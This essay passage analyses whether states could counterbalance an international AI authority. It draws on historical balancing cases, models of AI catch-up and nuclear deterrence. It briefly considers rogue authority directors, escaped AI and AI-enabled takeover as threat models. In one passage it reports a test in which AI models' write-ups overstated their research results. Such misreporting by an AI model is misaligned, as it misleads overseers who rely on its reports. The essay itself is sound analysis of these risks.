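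The consultants at least had a fairly clear line between dangerous and safe activities. They expected new knowledge to move it, and thought it would be hard to decide which changes needed governments' consent and which the Atomic Development Authority could make alone. In AI, better algorithms would move the line constantly. Each time MacAskill's project lowered its training threshold, it would extend its control to work that members had been free to do, so the founders would need to decide in advance who must agree to such a change.

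The most important difference is that the founders of an AI authority have to fear the authority itself. The 1946 plan guards against a government that seizes the plants, but contains much less about what would happen if the Atomic Development Authority turned against its members. Some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority in roughly the way that congressional committees oversee American agencies, and its staff would come from many countries. The consultants thought that none of this presented "insuperable difficulties", and for their purposes they may have been right. If the Authority's directors had turned against its members, they would have had a lot of uranium but no air force to deliver a bomb. An AI authority's directors might be able to do great harm over the internet without any government's help.

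Spreading the sites would still give members some protection against such directors, as long as the authority could not defend its data centres against the countries hosting them. Each host could then enter and turn off the power. The consultants regarded the Atomic Development Authority's inability to defend its plants against host countries as a weakness. Armed robots, or simply a well-trained security force, could remove this protection from an AI authority's members. The founders would therefore have to forbid the authority to defend its data centres against their hosts, even though they would also want it to keep thieves out.

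## How often balancing has worked in the past

The founders would have less need to design a balance if they could count on states to create one later. For a long time the evidence that states balance against a dominant power came mostly from modern Europe, where Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each faced a coalition and lost. Political scientists have since looked at other times and places, where balancing has a much worse record.

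### Armies and navies

In a 2005 article, the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tested whether Europe's great powers had combined against the strongest of them between 1495 and 1999. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), a later paper of theirs, summarises their finding that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that. An authority with a modest lead might therefore provoke no coalition, and its members might start to organise only once the lead was alarming. In Europe, states that organised this late usually still had time, because even Napoleon took years to conquer his neighbours.

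Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) compared how often great powers allied against the world's leading sea power and how often they allied with it. The Netherlands held that position in the seventeenth century, followed by Britain and then the United States. Coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer than coalitions against the leading power in Europe. As the sea power's share of naval strength rose, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller while alliances with it became larger and more frequent, which is the reverse of what Waltz's theory would suggest.

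Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. An army can cross a frontier, depose a government and occupy the country. A leading sea power has a smaller army and mainly wants access to markets, so other great powers may resent its terms of trade without fearing for their independence. They may also want its help against a neighbour. There are exceptions, such as when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain in the American War of Independence.

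Another possible explanation for the pattern is that some governments may have feared Britain but seen no way to defeat it, because fighting a sea power requires a fleet, and fleets are expensive and slow to build. The growth in alliances with the leader counts somewhat against this, since a government that felt helpless could have stayed neutral, but frightened governments sometimes ally with the state they fear.

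The authority would at first resemble a sea power, because it would have no army or territorial claims and would offer products that other countries wanted. If Levy and Thompson's results carried over, a bigger lead would bring it more allies. The danger is that it might later gain the means to control governments directly, after most of them had grown used to working with it.

Something like this happened in India. The English East India Company arrived in the early seventeenth century to trade, and for about 150 years it held little more than a few fortified ports. After its victory at Plassey in 1757 it took control of Bengal, whose taxes helped pay for a large army of Indian soldiers. Indian rulers then helped it defeat one another. The Marathas and Hyderabad fought on its side against Mysore in 1790–92, and by 1818 the Company had defeated the Marathas as well. Levy and Thompson's argument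 concerns relations among great powers, so this case doesn't contradict it. But even today's great powers might be in the position of the Indian states next to an authority with superintelligence.

### Seven systems outside modern Europe

In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and seven colleagues (2007) looked well beyond modern Europe to examine whether states usually balance against a potential hegemon, and whether the usual result is a balance of power. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies covering seven international systems, with two of the studies on Rome.

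| System | Period | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ancient Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated until the Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion |
| Mediterranean | Rise of Rome | Rome conquered its rivals |
| Northern India | About 600–232 BC | The kingdom of Magadha conquered most of the others |
| China | To 221 BC | Qin conquered all the others |
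| Mexico and its neighbours | From about 1400 | The Aztecs dominated much of the region, then Spain took it |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China ranked above its neighbours for most of the period |

By this count, one state came to dominate most of the system in six of the seven cases. Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, which does not require conquest. Korea, for example, kept its own kings while sending tribute to Ming China.

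Seven systems are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since Rome went on to absorb Greece. Historians also know more about regions that an empire unified, because empires keep records. The sample is still large enough to rule out the idea that balance is the normal result when several states share a region. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), concluded that they gave strong grounds for rejecting balance as the normal condition of international politics. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he allowed that a weaker version of the theory might survive, in which states face the pressures Waltz described but a balance doesn't necessarily result.

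Kaufman and colleagues suggest that states often failed to balance because they were tempted to let others do the fighting and because governments often could not tell which rival was the real danger. Several states might want to dominate, and a coalition against one could clear the way for another. The city of Tlaxcala, which the Aztecs had never conquered, joined the Spanish in 1519 and helped them destroy the Aztec capital. Spain then ruled the whole region, including Tlaxcala. States that turned to a rogue company or an escaped AI for help against the authority could make the same mistake.

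Europe also had help from outside. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who observed that new powers at the edges of the European system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered it and restored the balance. If an authority were worldwide, there would be no outside powers to do this. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, still finds it puzzling that balancing blocked hegemony in Europe but not in other continental systems, including ancient China.

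### How Qin defeated its rivals

Ancient China is the case most like Europe, because it had several large states that fought, traded and made alliances for centuries. Victoria Tin-bor Hui compared the two in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). As Kaufman and colleagues explain, she stresses that an aspiring hegemon can gain an advantage by strengthening itself through reform and by dividing its opponents.

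In the mid-fourth century BC, Qin was one of seven major states and not the strongest. It lay in the west, behind mountains that made it hard to invade. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered households, held neighbours responsible for one another's crimes, and rewarded soldiers with rank and land according to how many enemy heads they brought back. These reforms let Qin tax and conscript its people unusually thoroughly.

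Other states tried similar reforms, and Shang Yang had learned from an earlier programme in the state of Wei. Copying a successful rival was much harder than knowing what to copy, because the reforms threatened powerful people. In Chu, nobles killed the reforming minister Wu Qi in 381 BC, as soon as the king who had protected him died. Qin's nobles had Shang Yang killed too, in 338 BC, but his reforms survived.

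The other states saw the danger. Five of them attacked Qin in 318 BC and lost. Qi, Han and Wei did better between 298 and 296, when they broke through the pass that guarded Qin and made it return some territory. After winning, they went back to fighting their neighbours. Such a coalition has to hold together for as long as the threat lasts, and Qin remained a threat for more than a century.

Qin also worked hard to divide its opponents. In about 313 BC, according to the historian Sima Qian, its envoy Zhang Yi promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (roughly 250 kilometres) if he abandoned his alliance with Qi. Once the king had done so, Zhang Yi claimed to have offered only six. The furious king attacked Qin without his former ally and lost some of his own land. Sima Qian wrote two centuries later and may have embellished the story, but Chu's defeat did happen.

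The worst mistake came in 284 BC. Qi had just annexed the smaller state of Song, and its frightened neighbours formed a coalition to stop it, which Qin joined. The coalition crushed Qi, which had been Qin's strongest rival in the east and never fully recovered. It was sensible for each member to balance against the state that worried it most that year, but doing so removed the best counterweight to Qin.

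In 260 BC Qin destroyed the main army of Zhao, the last state that could match it in the field. Zhao had asked Qi for grain during the campaign, and Qi had refused. Chu and Wei rescued Zhao's capital three years later, and a coalition beat Qin again in 247, but the last joint attack failed in 241. From 230 Qin conquered its six rivals one by one. Qi stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell, then surrendered in 221 with hardly a fight.

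The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, but the seven states returned only briefly. After a few years of civil war, the Han dynasty reunited most of China and ruled it for most of the next four centuries. If states brought down an AI authority, someone else might likewise take over its powers, especially if its models survived.

### The Soviet answer to the American atomic monopoly

The best precedent for breaking a monopoly on a dangerous technology is much more encouraging. The United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, and the Soviet Union, working alone, tested its own on 29 August 1949, four years after a war that had killed more than 20 million of its people.

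Espionage greatly helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet leadership chose to copy this design for its first test because it was known to work. Within days of Hiroshima, the American government had also published the Smyth Report, an official account of its project that left out the bomb's design but showed foreign scientists which methods of producing fissile material had succeeded. The historian David Holloway estimated that without the spies the Soviet Union would still have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

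The Soviet Union also needed uranium and reactors, which its spies could not supply. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had run a small Soviet programme since 1943. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave it almost unlimited priority and put Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, in charge. Soviet teams seized more than a hundred tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and the government opened mines in Central Asia and eastern Europe. Prisoners did much of the construction. Kurchatov's first reactor ran in Moscow in December 1946, and a much larger one in the Urals began producing plutonium for the bomb in 1948.

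The American atomic monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in the middle of 1948. Each took a team of 39 men about two days to assemble, and only around thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. Stalin could therefore refuse American demands before he had a bomb, and in June 1948 he felt safe enough to blockade West Berlin. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, but Truman did not.

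A state trying to break the authority's monopoly could hope for similar advantages. It might steal models, devote its whole economy to the effort and rely on its army in the meantime. But an AI model stolen from the authority might be obsolete by the time the state had enough computing power to use it widely, whereas a bomb designed in 1945 could still destroy a city in 1949. American bombs also did not help the United States design better ones. If the authority's AI could improve itself, the authority's progress would speed up while the state was trying to catch up.

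The Soviet Union had also never agreed to stop developing nuclear weapons. It had a working programme before Hiroshima and no foreign inspectors, while a member of the authority would have closed its programme and let inspectors in. Even with these advantages, the Soviet test in 1949 ended the American monopoly without making the two sides equal, because the United States had well over a hundred bombs by then. In the terms used here for success against the authority, the Soviet Union achieved refusal from the start but took many more years to achieve matching.

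### Why no coalition formed against the United States

No country organised a military alliance to counterbalance the United States after 1991, although its lead should have alarmed every other state if power alone is alarming. Ikenberry writes in the collection *America Unrivaled* that the United States accounted for roughly 80% of the world's military research and development by the end of the 1990s. Even France did not organise an alliance, although its foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said openly in 1999 that its entire foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power.

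Scholars disagree about why other great powers have not balanced militarily against the United States. Wohlforth thinks the American lead was too large to challenge. Levy and Thompson think other great powers had little to fear from a distant sea power, which is close to Walt's view that states balance against threats. Paul argues in *Restraining Great Powers* (2018) that states did balance, but softly, through obstruction rather than arms, because of strong institutions, norms against conquest and the size of the American lead. Kaufman and colleagues report that critics such as Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander see soft balancing as "traditional diplomatic friction" under another name.

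The behaviour of America's allies helps to choose between these explanations. Germany and Japan could both have built nuclear weapons for much less than the cost of matching American forces. If they had feared the United States but thought it too strong to challenge with conventional forces, nuclear weapons would have been the obvious response. Germany instead reaffirmed in 1990 that it would not have them and then cut its armed forces, which is hard to reconcile with fear of the United States. China, which did have reason to fear American intervention over Taiwan, increased its military spending rapidly from the 1990s on. Germany and China faced the same American lead, so fear seems to explain more of the difference between them than the size of the lead does.

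Some think the coalition was merely late. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, reports the argument that pursuing global hegemony provokes other powers to balance against it. China, Russia and Iran have worked together more closely in recent years. But as late as 2011, even a critic of Brooks and Wohlforth accepted that there was little evidence of powerful states trying to overthrow the unipolar system, so if this is a late response, it took at least twenty years.

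If states did not balance against the United States because it was too far ahead, an authority with a larger lead would be even safer from a coalition. If they instead did not fear it enough, they might react strongly to an authority they feared more, and the American case would be little evidence of whether they could succeed. The evidence from Germany and Japan favours the second explanation. This modestly improves the prospects for rebalancing, provided that states came to fear the authority while they could still act against it.

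### Neighbours, outsiders and members

Kaufman and colleagues note that balance-of-power theorists expect a hegemon's neighbours to resist first, because they are the most likely victims and can fight from behind their own defences instead of sending an army abroad. Distant states can join later. An authority that acted mainly through software would have no such neighbours, so no country would have a special reason to go first. The countries hosting its data centres are a partial exception, but it might also treat them best.

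Robert Gilpin, whom Kaufman and colleagues cite, saw a historical tendency for a dominant state's military and economic methods to spread to other states. Ancient Chinese states copied one another's reforms, and the Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb. But Qin still conquered the other Chinese states, so copying may not be enough, and the authority's treaty would make it illegal.

Few hegemons were institutions to which their rivals belonged. Kaufman and colleagues found no important international organisations in the ancient world, but the Delian League came fairly close to being one. Athens and many other Greek cities founded it in 478 BC to continue the war against Persia. Members could contribute ships and crews or pay money, and most came to prefer paying. Athens spent the money on its own fleet. As the historian Thucydides observed, the allies who had paid were therefore badly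 prepared when they later wanted to leave.

The island of Naxos tried to leave the Delian League within about a decade of its founding, and Athens forced it back in. Thasos, which still had a fleet, rebelled in 465 BC and held out for more than two years before it had to surrender its ships and pull down its walls. In 454 the League's treasury moved to Athens. By the time the Peloponnesian War began in 431, only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still supplied ships of their own.

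The Delian League is only one case, and because Athens was a state with an army long before it led the League, the case resembles an authority captured by its strongest member more than one whose directors had gone rogue. It is still the nearest historical match for governments that hand over a capability for common safety and then need it back. Athens finally lost its empire in 404 BC to Sparta, which had never joined the League and paid for its victorious fleet largely with Persian money. Discontented members of a worldwide AI authority would have no comparable outside power to turn to.

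## Whether the capability gap would widen or close

The Soviet Union took four years to end the American atomic monopoly, and the plutonium bomb design it copied was still effective by then. A state trying to match the authority, however, would be chasing AI that kept improving. Progress in AI may speed up further progress, which would favour the leader. But followers can copy the leader's discoveries, which is usually quicker than making them independently.

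### When the larger side grows faster

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone. It could not do so under ordinary exponential growth. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

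AGI could change this if it came with robots able to do physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it got bigger. (Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.) He describes this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is how strongly size feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times the current size, so an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster. Mathematicians call the resulting curve hyperbolic. With k = 0.05 and starting sizes of 1.5 and 1, the two economies develop like this:

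| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 | 60 | 2.9 | 21 |

The larger economy would become infinite a few months after year 13. No real economy could do that, but the equation might still describe a period of very fast growth before the economy reached some limit. The ratio takes ten years to double and then rises sevenfold in the next three, so a government that waited until its economy was a third the size of the larger one would be too late to rebalance.

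Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If everyone else formed a trading bloc, the bloc would have three-quarters and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70% if AI raised its share as industrialisation once raised Britain's, and says that it and its allies together already have more than half. MacAskill's nine founders have a little under half at market exchange rates, so a few more European members would give the authority's members more than half. A counter-coalition made up only of outsiders would then start with less than half.

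Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, and chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson replies that a leader could choose to do without trade. If an end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get terms that preserved its lead. This reply assumes that the break would hurt every country about equally. A leader that relied on one foreign machine might suffer much more than the country that made it.

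Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might choose not to form the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could overcome this worry, and so could a government that can stop part of its country from breaking away. The authority's smaller founders would have neither protection unless the authority itself became such a government.

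The authority would also start with a very small economy, which makes it more like the company Davidson discusses in an appendix. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI would have almost all the world's best cognitive labour but few factories or machines. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company had $1 trillion of that and rivals would catch up in AI within nine months, it would need to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else (2^9 = 512). He would bet against this happening straight after AGI, when he expects a doubling to take about a year, though he later judged it more plausible once AI had rapidly improved its own software. At one doubling a year, the company would need nearly nine years even if no other economy grew. Hyperbolic growth in the wider economy is therefore a greater danger if a large member has captured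 the authority than if its directors have gone rogue.

### How copying can hold a gap steady

Davidson is fairly convinced by one objection to his argument, diffusion, which is the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build.

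A simple model shows how much copying matters. Suppose that the leader gains *g* units of capability a year and a follower gains *h* through its own research. The follower also copies a share *d* of the gap between them each year. The gap stops changing when the amount copied equals the leader's extra progress, so

gap = (g − h) / d

With g = 2 and h = 1, the leader's own research adds 2 units of capability a year and the follower's adds 1. If the follower copies half the gap each year (d = 0.5), the gap settles at 2 units, or one year of the leader's progress. If it copies only a tenth (d = 0.1), the gap settles at 10 units, or five years. The gap eventually stops growing even if the leader always does twice as much research as the follower, as long as some copying continues and the leader's progress does not accelerate.

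Cutting off copying also takes a long time to have its full effect. If d fell from 0.5 to 0.1 overnight, the gap would eventually grow from one year to five, but it would take about seven years to reach three. Members that noticed the authority becoming more secretive would have some time to respond, provided their own research continued.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Its companies would want to sell their AI abroad, and its government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Most of the world's workers and factories are also in other countries. If American AI taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. Spies and hackers would steal some of the technology that wasn't sold, and anyone who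 bought a chip or a robot could take it apart to learn how it works. Davidson thinks the effort is most likely to come from the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips, or from a small group that had seized power. He is unsure whether it would succeed.

### How far behind the followers are today

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the best public indication of how quickly followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several earlier releases had similar lags at release, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

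Other measurements mostly put the lag at a matter of months too. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how long a task models can complete and puts open models about 4.4 months behind. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year, which is hard to believe because their developers rely partly on copying closed models. Mozilla also campaigns for open source, which is another reason to treat this finding with caution. The lag has probably not changed much.

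Followers are somewhat further behind in hacking, which would matter a good deal in a conflict with the authority. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

All these figures may understate how far the followers lag. They compare models that the public can use, and as Raschka points out, the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on those with secret questions. Even so, a lag of less than a year is short for a country like China, which has received only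 about a tenth of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

People disagree about how much of this success comes from copying. The argument centres on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can collect those outputs by sending millions of questions to a rival's model, so, as Davidson points out, a country that sells access to its AI gives others the chance to distil it. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. But distillation is also a standard technique for making smaller versions of a developer's own models, and the accusations don't establish how much of the followers' progress comes from it.

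Whether followers need access to the leader's models matters for rebalancing, because a leader can stop selling access much more easily than it can stop foreigners from doing good research. One recent case suggests that followers can manage without access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and offered it only to selected defenders. About five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai had an open-weight model that could do similar work, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its rivals, but the dates are clear enough. Withholding the model from ordinary customers did not give Anthropic a lead of years. However, Z.ai could still have learned from other American models, and no treaty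 stopped it from training its own.

### AI that does AI research

The catch-up model assumed that the leader gained the same amount, *g*, every year. If AI took over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, *g* would rise with each generation.

A test by Epoch AI suggests that AI cannot yet do this work unaided. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised processors to invent a better way of refining a trained model. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance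 produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short of it.

This was one task, and AI research involves many others. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, but that they had much more trouble with open-ended research in two case studies. But a government should not count on the limits seen in the autumn of 2026 lasting. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". An authority founded some years from now might have automated researchers from the start.

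If it did, its progress might still not follow a curve like the one in Davidson's equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks such a curve is harder to achieve than the usual models imply. Those models treat improvement as continuous, so that any gain immediately speeds up the next. But an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of one round of this process the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot become infinite by any particular date.

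For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the time between generations must shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the total improvement must exceed any fixed limit. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that researchers who are themselves software need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computers would be infinitely fast after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, computers would instead be 32 times faster after four years and 512 times faster after five. That increase is finite but would be large enough to alarm a rival.

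Ord thinks AI capability will probably grow at an accelerating rate while AI takes over the research, then grow exponentially at a very fast but steady rate, and finally plateau. During the fast period, a short lag could become much more serious. If capability doubles every year, a rival four months behind has about 79% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same rival has about 6%. Followers could therefore stay four months behind, which would look like success in Raschka's figures, and still become too weak to resist.

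The lag might grow beyond four months. If the leader had automated its research and was moving ten times as fast as people could, a follower that still relied on people would fall behind by another nine years of human progress every year. But automation would also make theft more valuable. A state that stole an automated researcher would close part of the gap at once and speed up its own research afterwards, if it had enough chips to run many copies.

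Followers could catch up if the leader's progress plateaued. A leader could reach the limits of its chips, training data or type of algorithm long before it reached any limit on intelligence itself. In the catch-up model, if the leader stopped ten units ahead, a follower that each year gained one unit on its own and copied a tenth of the remaining gap would catch up in about seven years. Davidson also expects followers to catch up when the leader reaches the limits of technology, unless the leader has used its temporary lead to secure a lasting advantage. He gives the example of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the first country to collect the rest could keep most of it.

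Governments would find it hard to know which of these paths they were on. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes later. Rising growth rates are some evidence of an explosion, but they also fit several very different futures. He suggests that governments might require frontier labs to report their generation times. The authority's treaty could impose the same duty on it. Members could then treat a sharp fall in the time needed to train a new model as a warning, and they could understand it without seeing the model.

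### What the authority would change

Competitors trail the leading AI companies by a few months in an industry where any company with enough money and chips is allowed to train a frontier model, and where the leaders sell access to theirs. The authority could bar others from training frontier models and withhold access to its own.

The training limit would stop members from building frontier models, which brings *h* close to zero in the catch-up model. With *g* still at 2, the gap would settle at two years of the authority's progress if members could close half of it each year by copying, or at ten years if they could close a tenth. If they could copy nothing, they would fall another year behind every year. Copying would probably become harder too, because people learn to use new techniques by building models with them, and members would no longer be building frontier models.

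Companies now trying to catch up with the frontier would also lose their incentive to do so. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue attracts further investment. Nobody would invest in a frontier model that the treaty made illegal to train. A member that later decided to break the treaty would need time to rebuild its own programme, on top of the time needed to close whatever gap had already opened.

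Davidson's main reason for expecting diffusion would also disappear. He thought American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad and their government would struggle to stop them. The authority would be the only seller, so it could refuse a customer without a competitor taking the business. It could also monitor customer accounts for signs of someone collecting answers to train a model, and it could sell only older models. If it sold only models at least two years old, distillation alone would be unlikely to bring a follower within two years of its best models.

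However, an authority that shut itself off completely would harm itself. Under the Forethought terms, outsiders would get cheap access to some of its models, and many governments would support it for such benefits. It would need foreign factories to make full use of its AI, and their workers would learn how to make the new products. Its staff would come from several countries, and some would take their knowledge home. The treaty also limits the operations used in training rather than the model's capability, so a follower with good algorithms, helped by answers from the authority's own products, might build quite a capable model without exceeding 10^27 operations. The authority could respond by lowering the limit, but under MacAskill's draft four of the nine founders might be able to block the change.

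The authority might also be slow. Its supporters want it to take time over safety, it would have no competitor to fear, and members could vote to delay new models. Suppose that a large country outside the treaty, such as China, kept gaining one unit a year on its own plus a tenth of the gap by copying, while the authority gained only 1.2 units. The gap would settle at two units, or about twenty months of the authority's progress. An outsider might accept that, but a slow authority could still have more chips and better models than anyone else, and it could speed up if it noticed a rival catching up.

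## Whether nuclear weapons would still protect dissenting states

A state years behind the authority in AI could not expect to catch up soon, but it might still be able to refuse the authority's demands. For the few states with nuclear weapons, that ability depends on whether the weapons would still deter an opponent with far better AI.

### Why a second strike protects the weaker side

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. States get it by making some of their weapons very hard to find or destroy. Britain puts all of its deployed weapons on submarines, Russia and China move some of their missiles around on trucks, and the United States uses submarines, bombers and hardened missile silos. Since one submarine can carry enough warheads to ruin a country, an attacker that misses one may gain nothing by striking first.

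In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons help weak states resist strong ones. Without them, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population, so a state's ability to resist depended largely on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares much more about the outcome.

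Nuclear weapons would best protect a state's vital interests, such as its government's survival, because a threat of nuclear war over a fine or a lost vote would be hard to believe. A demand to close a secret AI project would fall in between. The government might see the project as its last chance of independence, but the authority might care just as much about closing it, because the authority exists to prevent such projects.

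A deterrent also needs something to threaten. If the United States had captured the authority, a dissenting state could threaten American cities, as Russia and China can today. Directors who had gone rogue would have no cities of their own, and a nuclear strike on their data centres would land on the territory of states that might be just as frightened of them. Nuclear retaliation would thus be a much clumsier threat against the organisation than against a captor state. (Threats to sabotage the data centres would be more precise, and do not require nuclear weapons.)

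### Why better AI might not defeat a deterrent

Fearon thinks an AI-enabled state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying an opponent's weapons before they could be used or by building a nearly perfect defence. He expects both to fail against a state that has arranged its forces well, even if that state has no advanced AI.

A perfect missile defence would lead states to look for other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of its concerns about American missile defence. A state defending itself can also make its actions harder to predict by choosing at random. If a general privately flips a coin to decide between two plans, no amount of intelligence will reveal the choice before the flip, because the information does not yet exist.

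Complexity is another obstacle to a disarming strike. The authority would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that depend on physical equipment. It could not rehearse the strike against the actual target, and its simulations would rest on assumptions about forces the other side was working hard to hide. Its leaders would therefore have no good way to tell whether a forecast of success was right.

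Destroying all of a state's missiles requires a very high success rate against each one. Suppose that a state has 300 missiles, each at a different location, and that an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying any one of them. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 300 only about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per missile, it succeeds 74% of the time. With the original 99% rate, a missile defence that stopped nine in ten of the surviving missiles would also give the attacker a 74% chance that none got through. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a decoy design that fooled the attacker once could fool it many times.

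*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, gives a rule for when such a gamble pays. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, a strike is worthwhile if

πV > (1 − π)D

where π is the chance of complete success, V is the value of success and D is the damage from retaliation. If D is 100, an attacker that is 74% sure needs a prize worth more than 35, and one that is 99% sure needs a prize worth only about 1. Permanent control of the world might look like a very large prize. But the attacker must also trust its estimate of π, and Fearon's point about rehearsal is that it has little reason to. The same paper holds that the loser of an AGI race has no second strike at all, because the winner would dominate it in every domain. That assumes the answer to the question at issue here, since a loser that still has its submarines can still retaliate.

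Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises him, Geist argues that even a superintelligent system could not solve the version of the sensor fusion problem that a disarming strike requires. Sensor fusion means combining readings from many different sensors into one picture, which an attacker has to do to track hidden weapons. Each reading might come from a real launcher, a decoy or nothing at all, and the number of ways to match readings to objects grows explosively as more are added. Geist bases his argument on results in theoretical computer science, but such results often leave room for good approximate answers. An approximate answer could help an attacker considerably, though it would not guarantee that the attacker had found every submarine.

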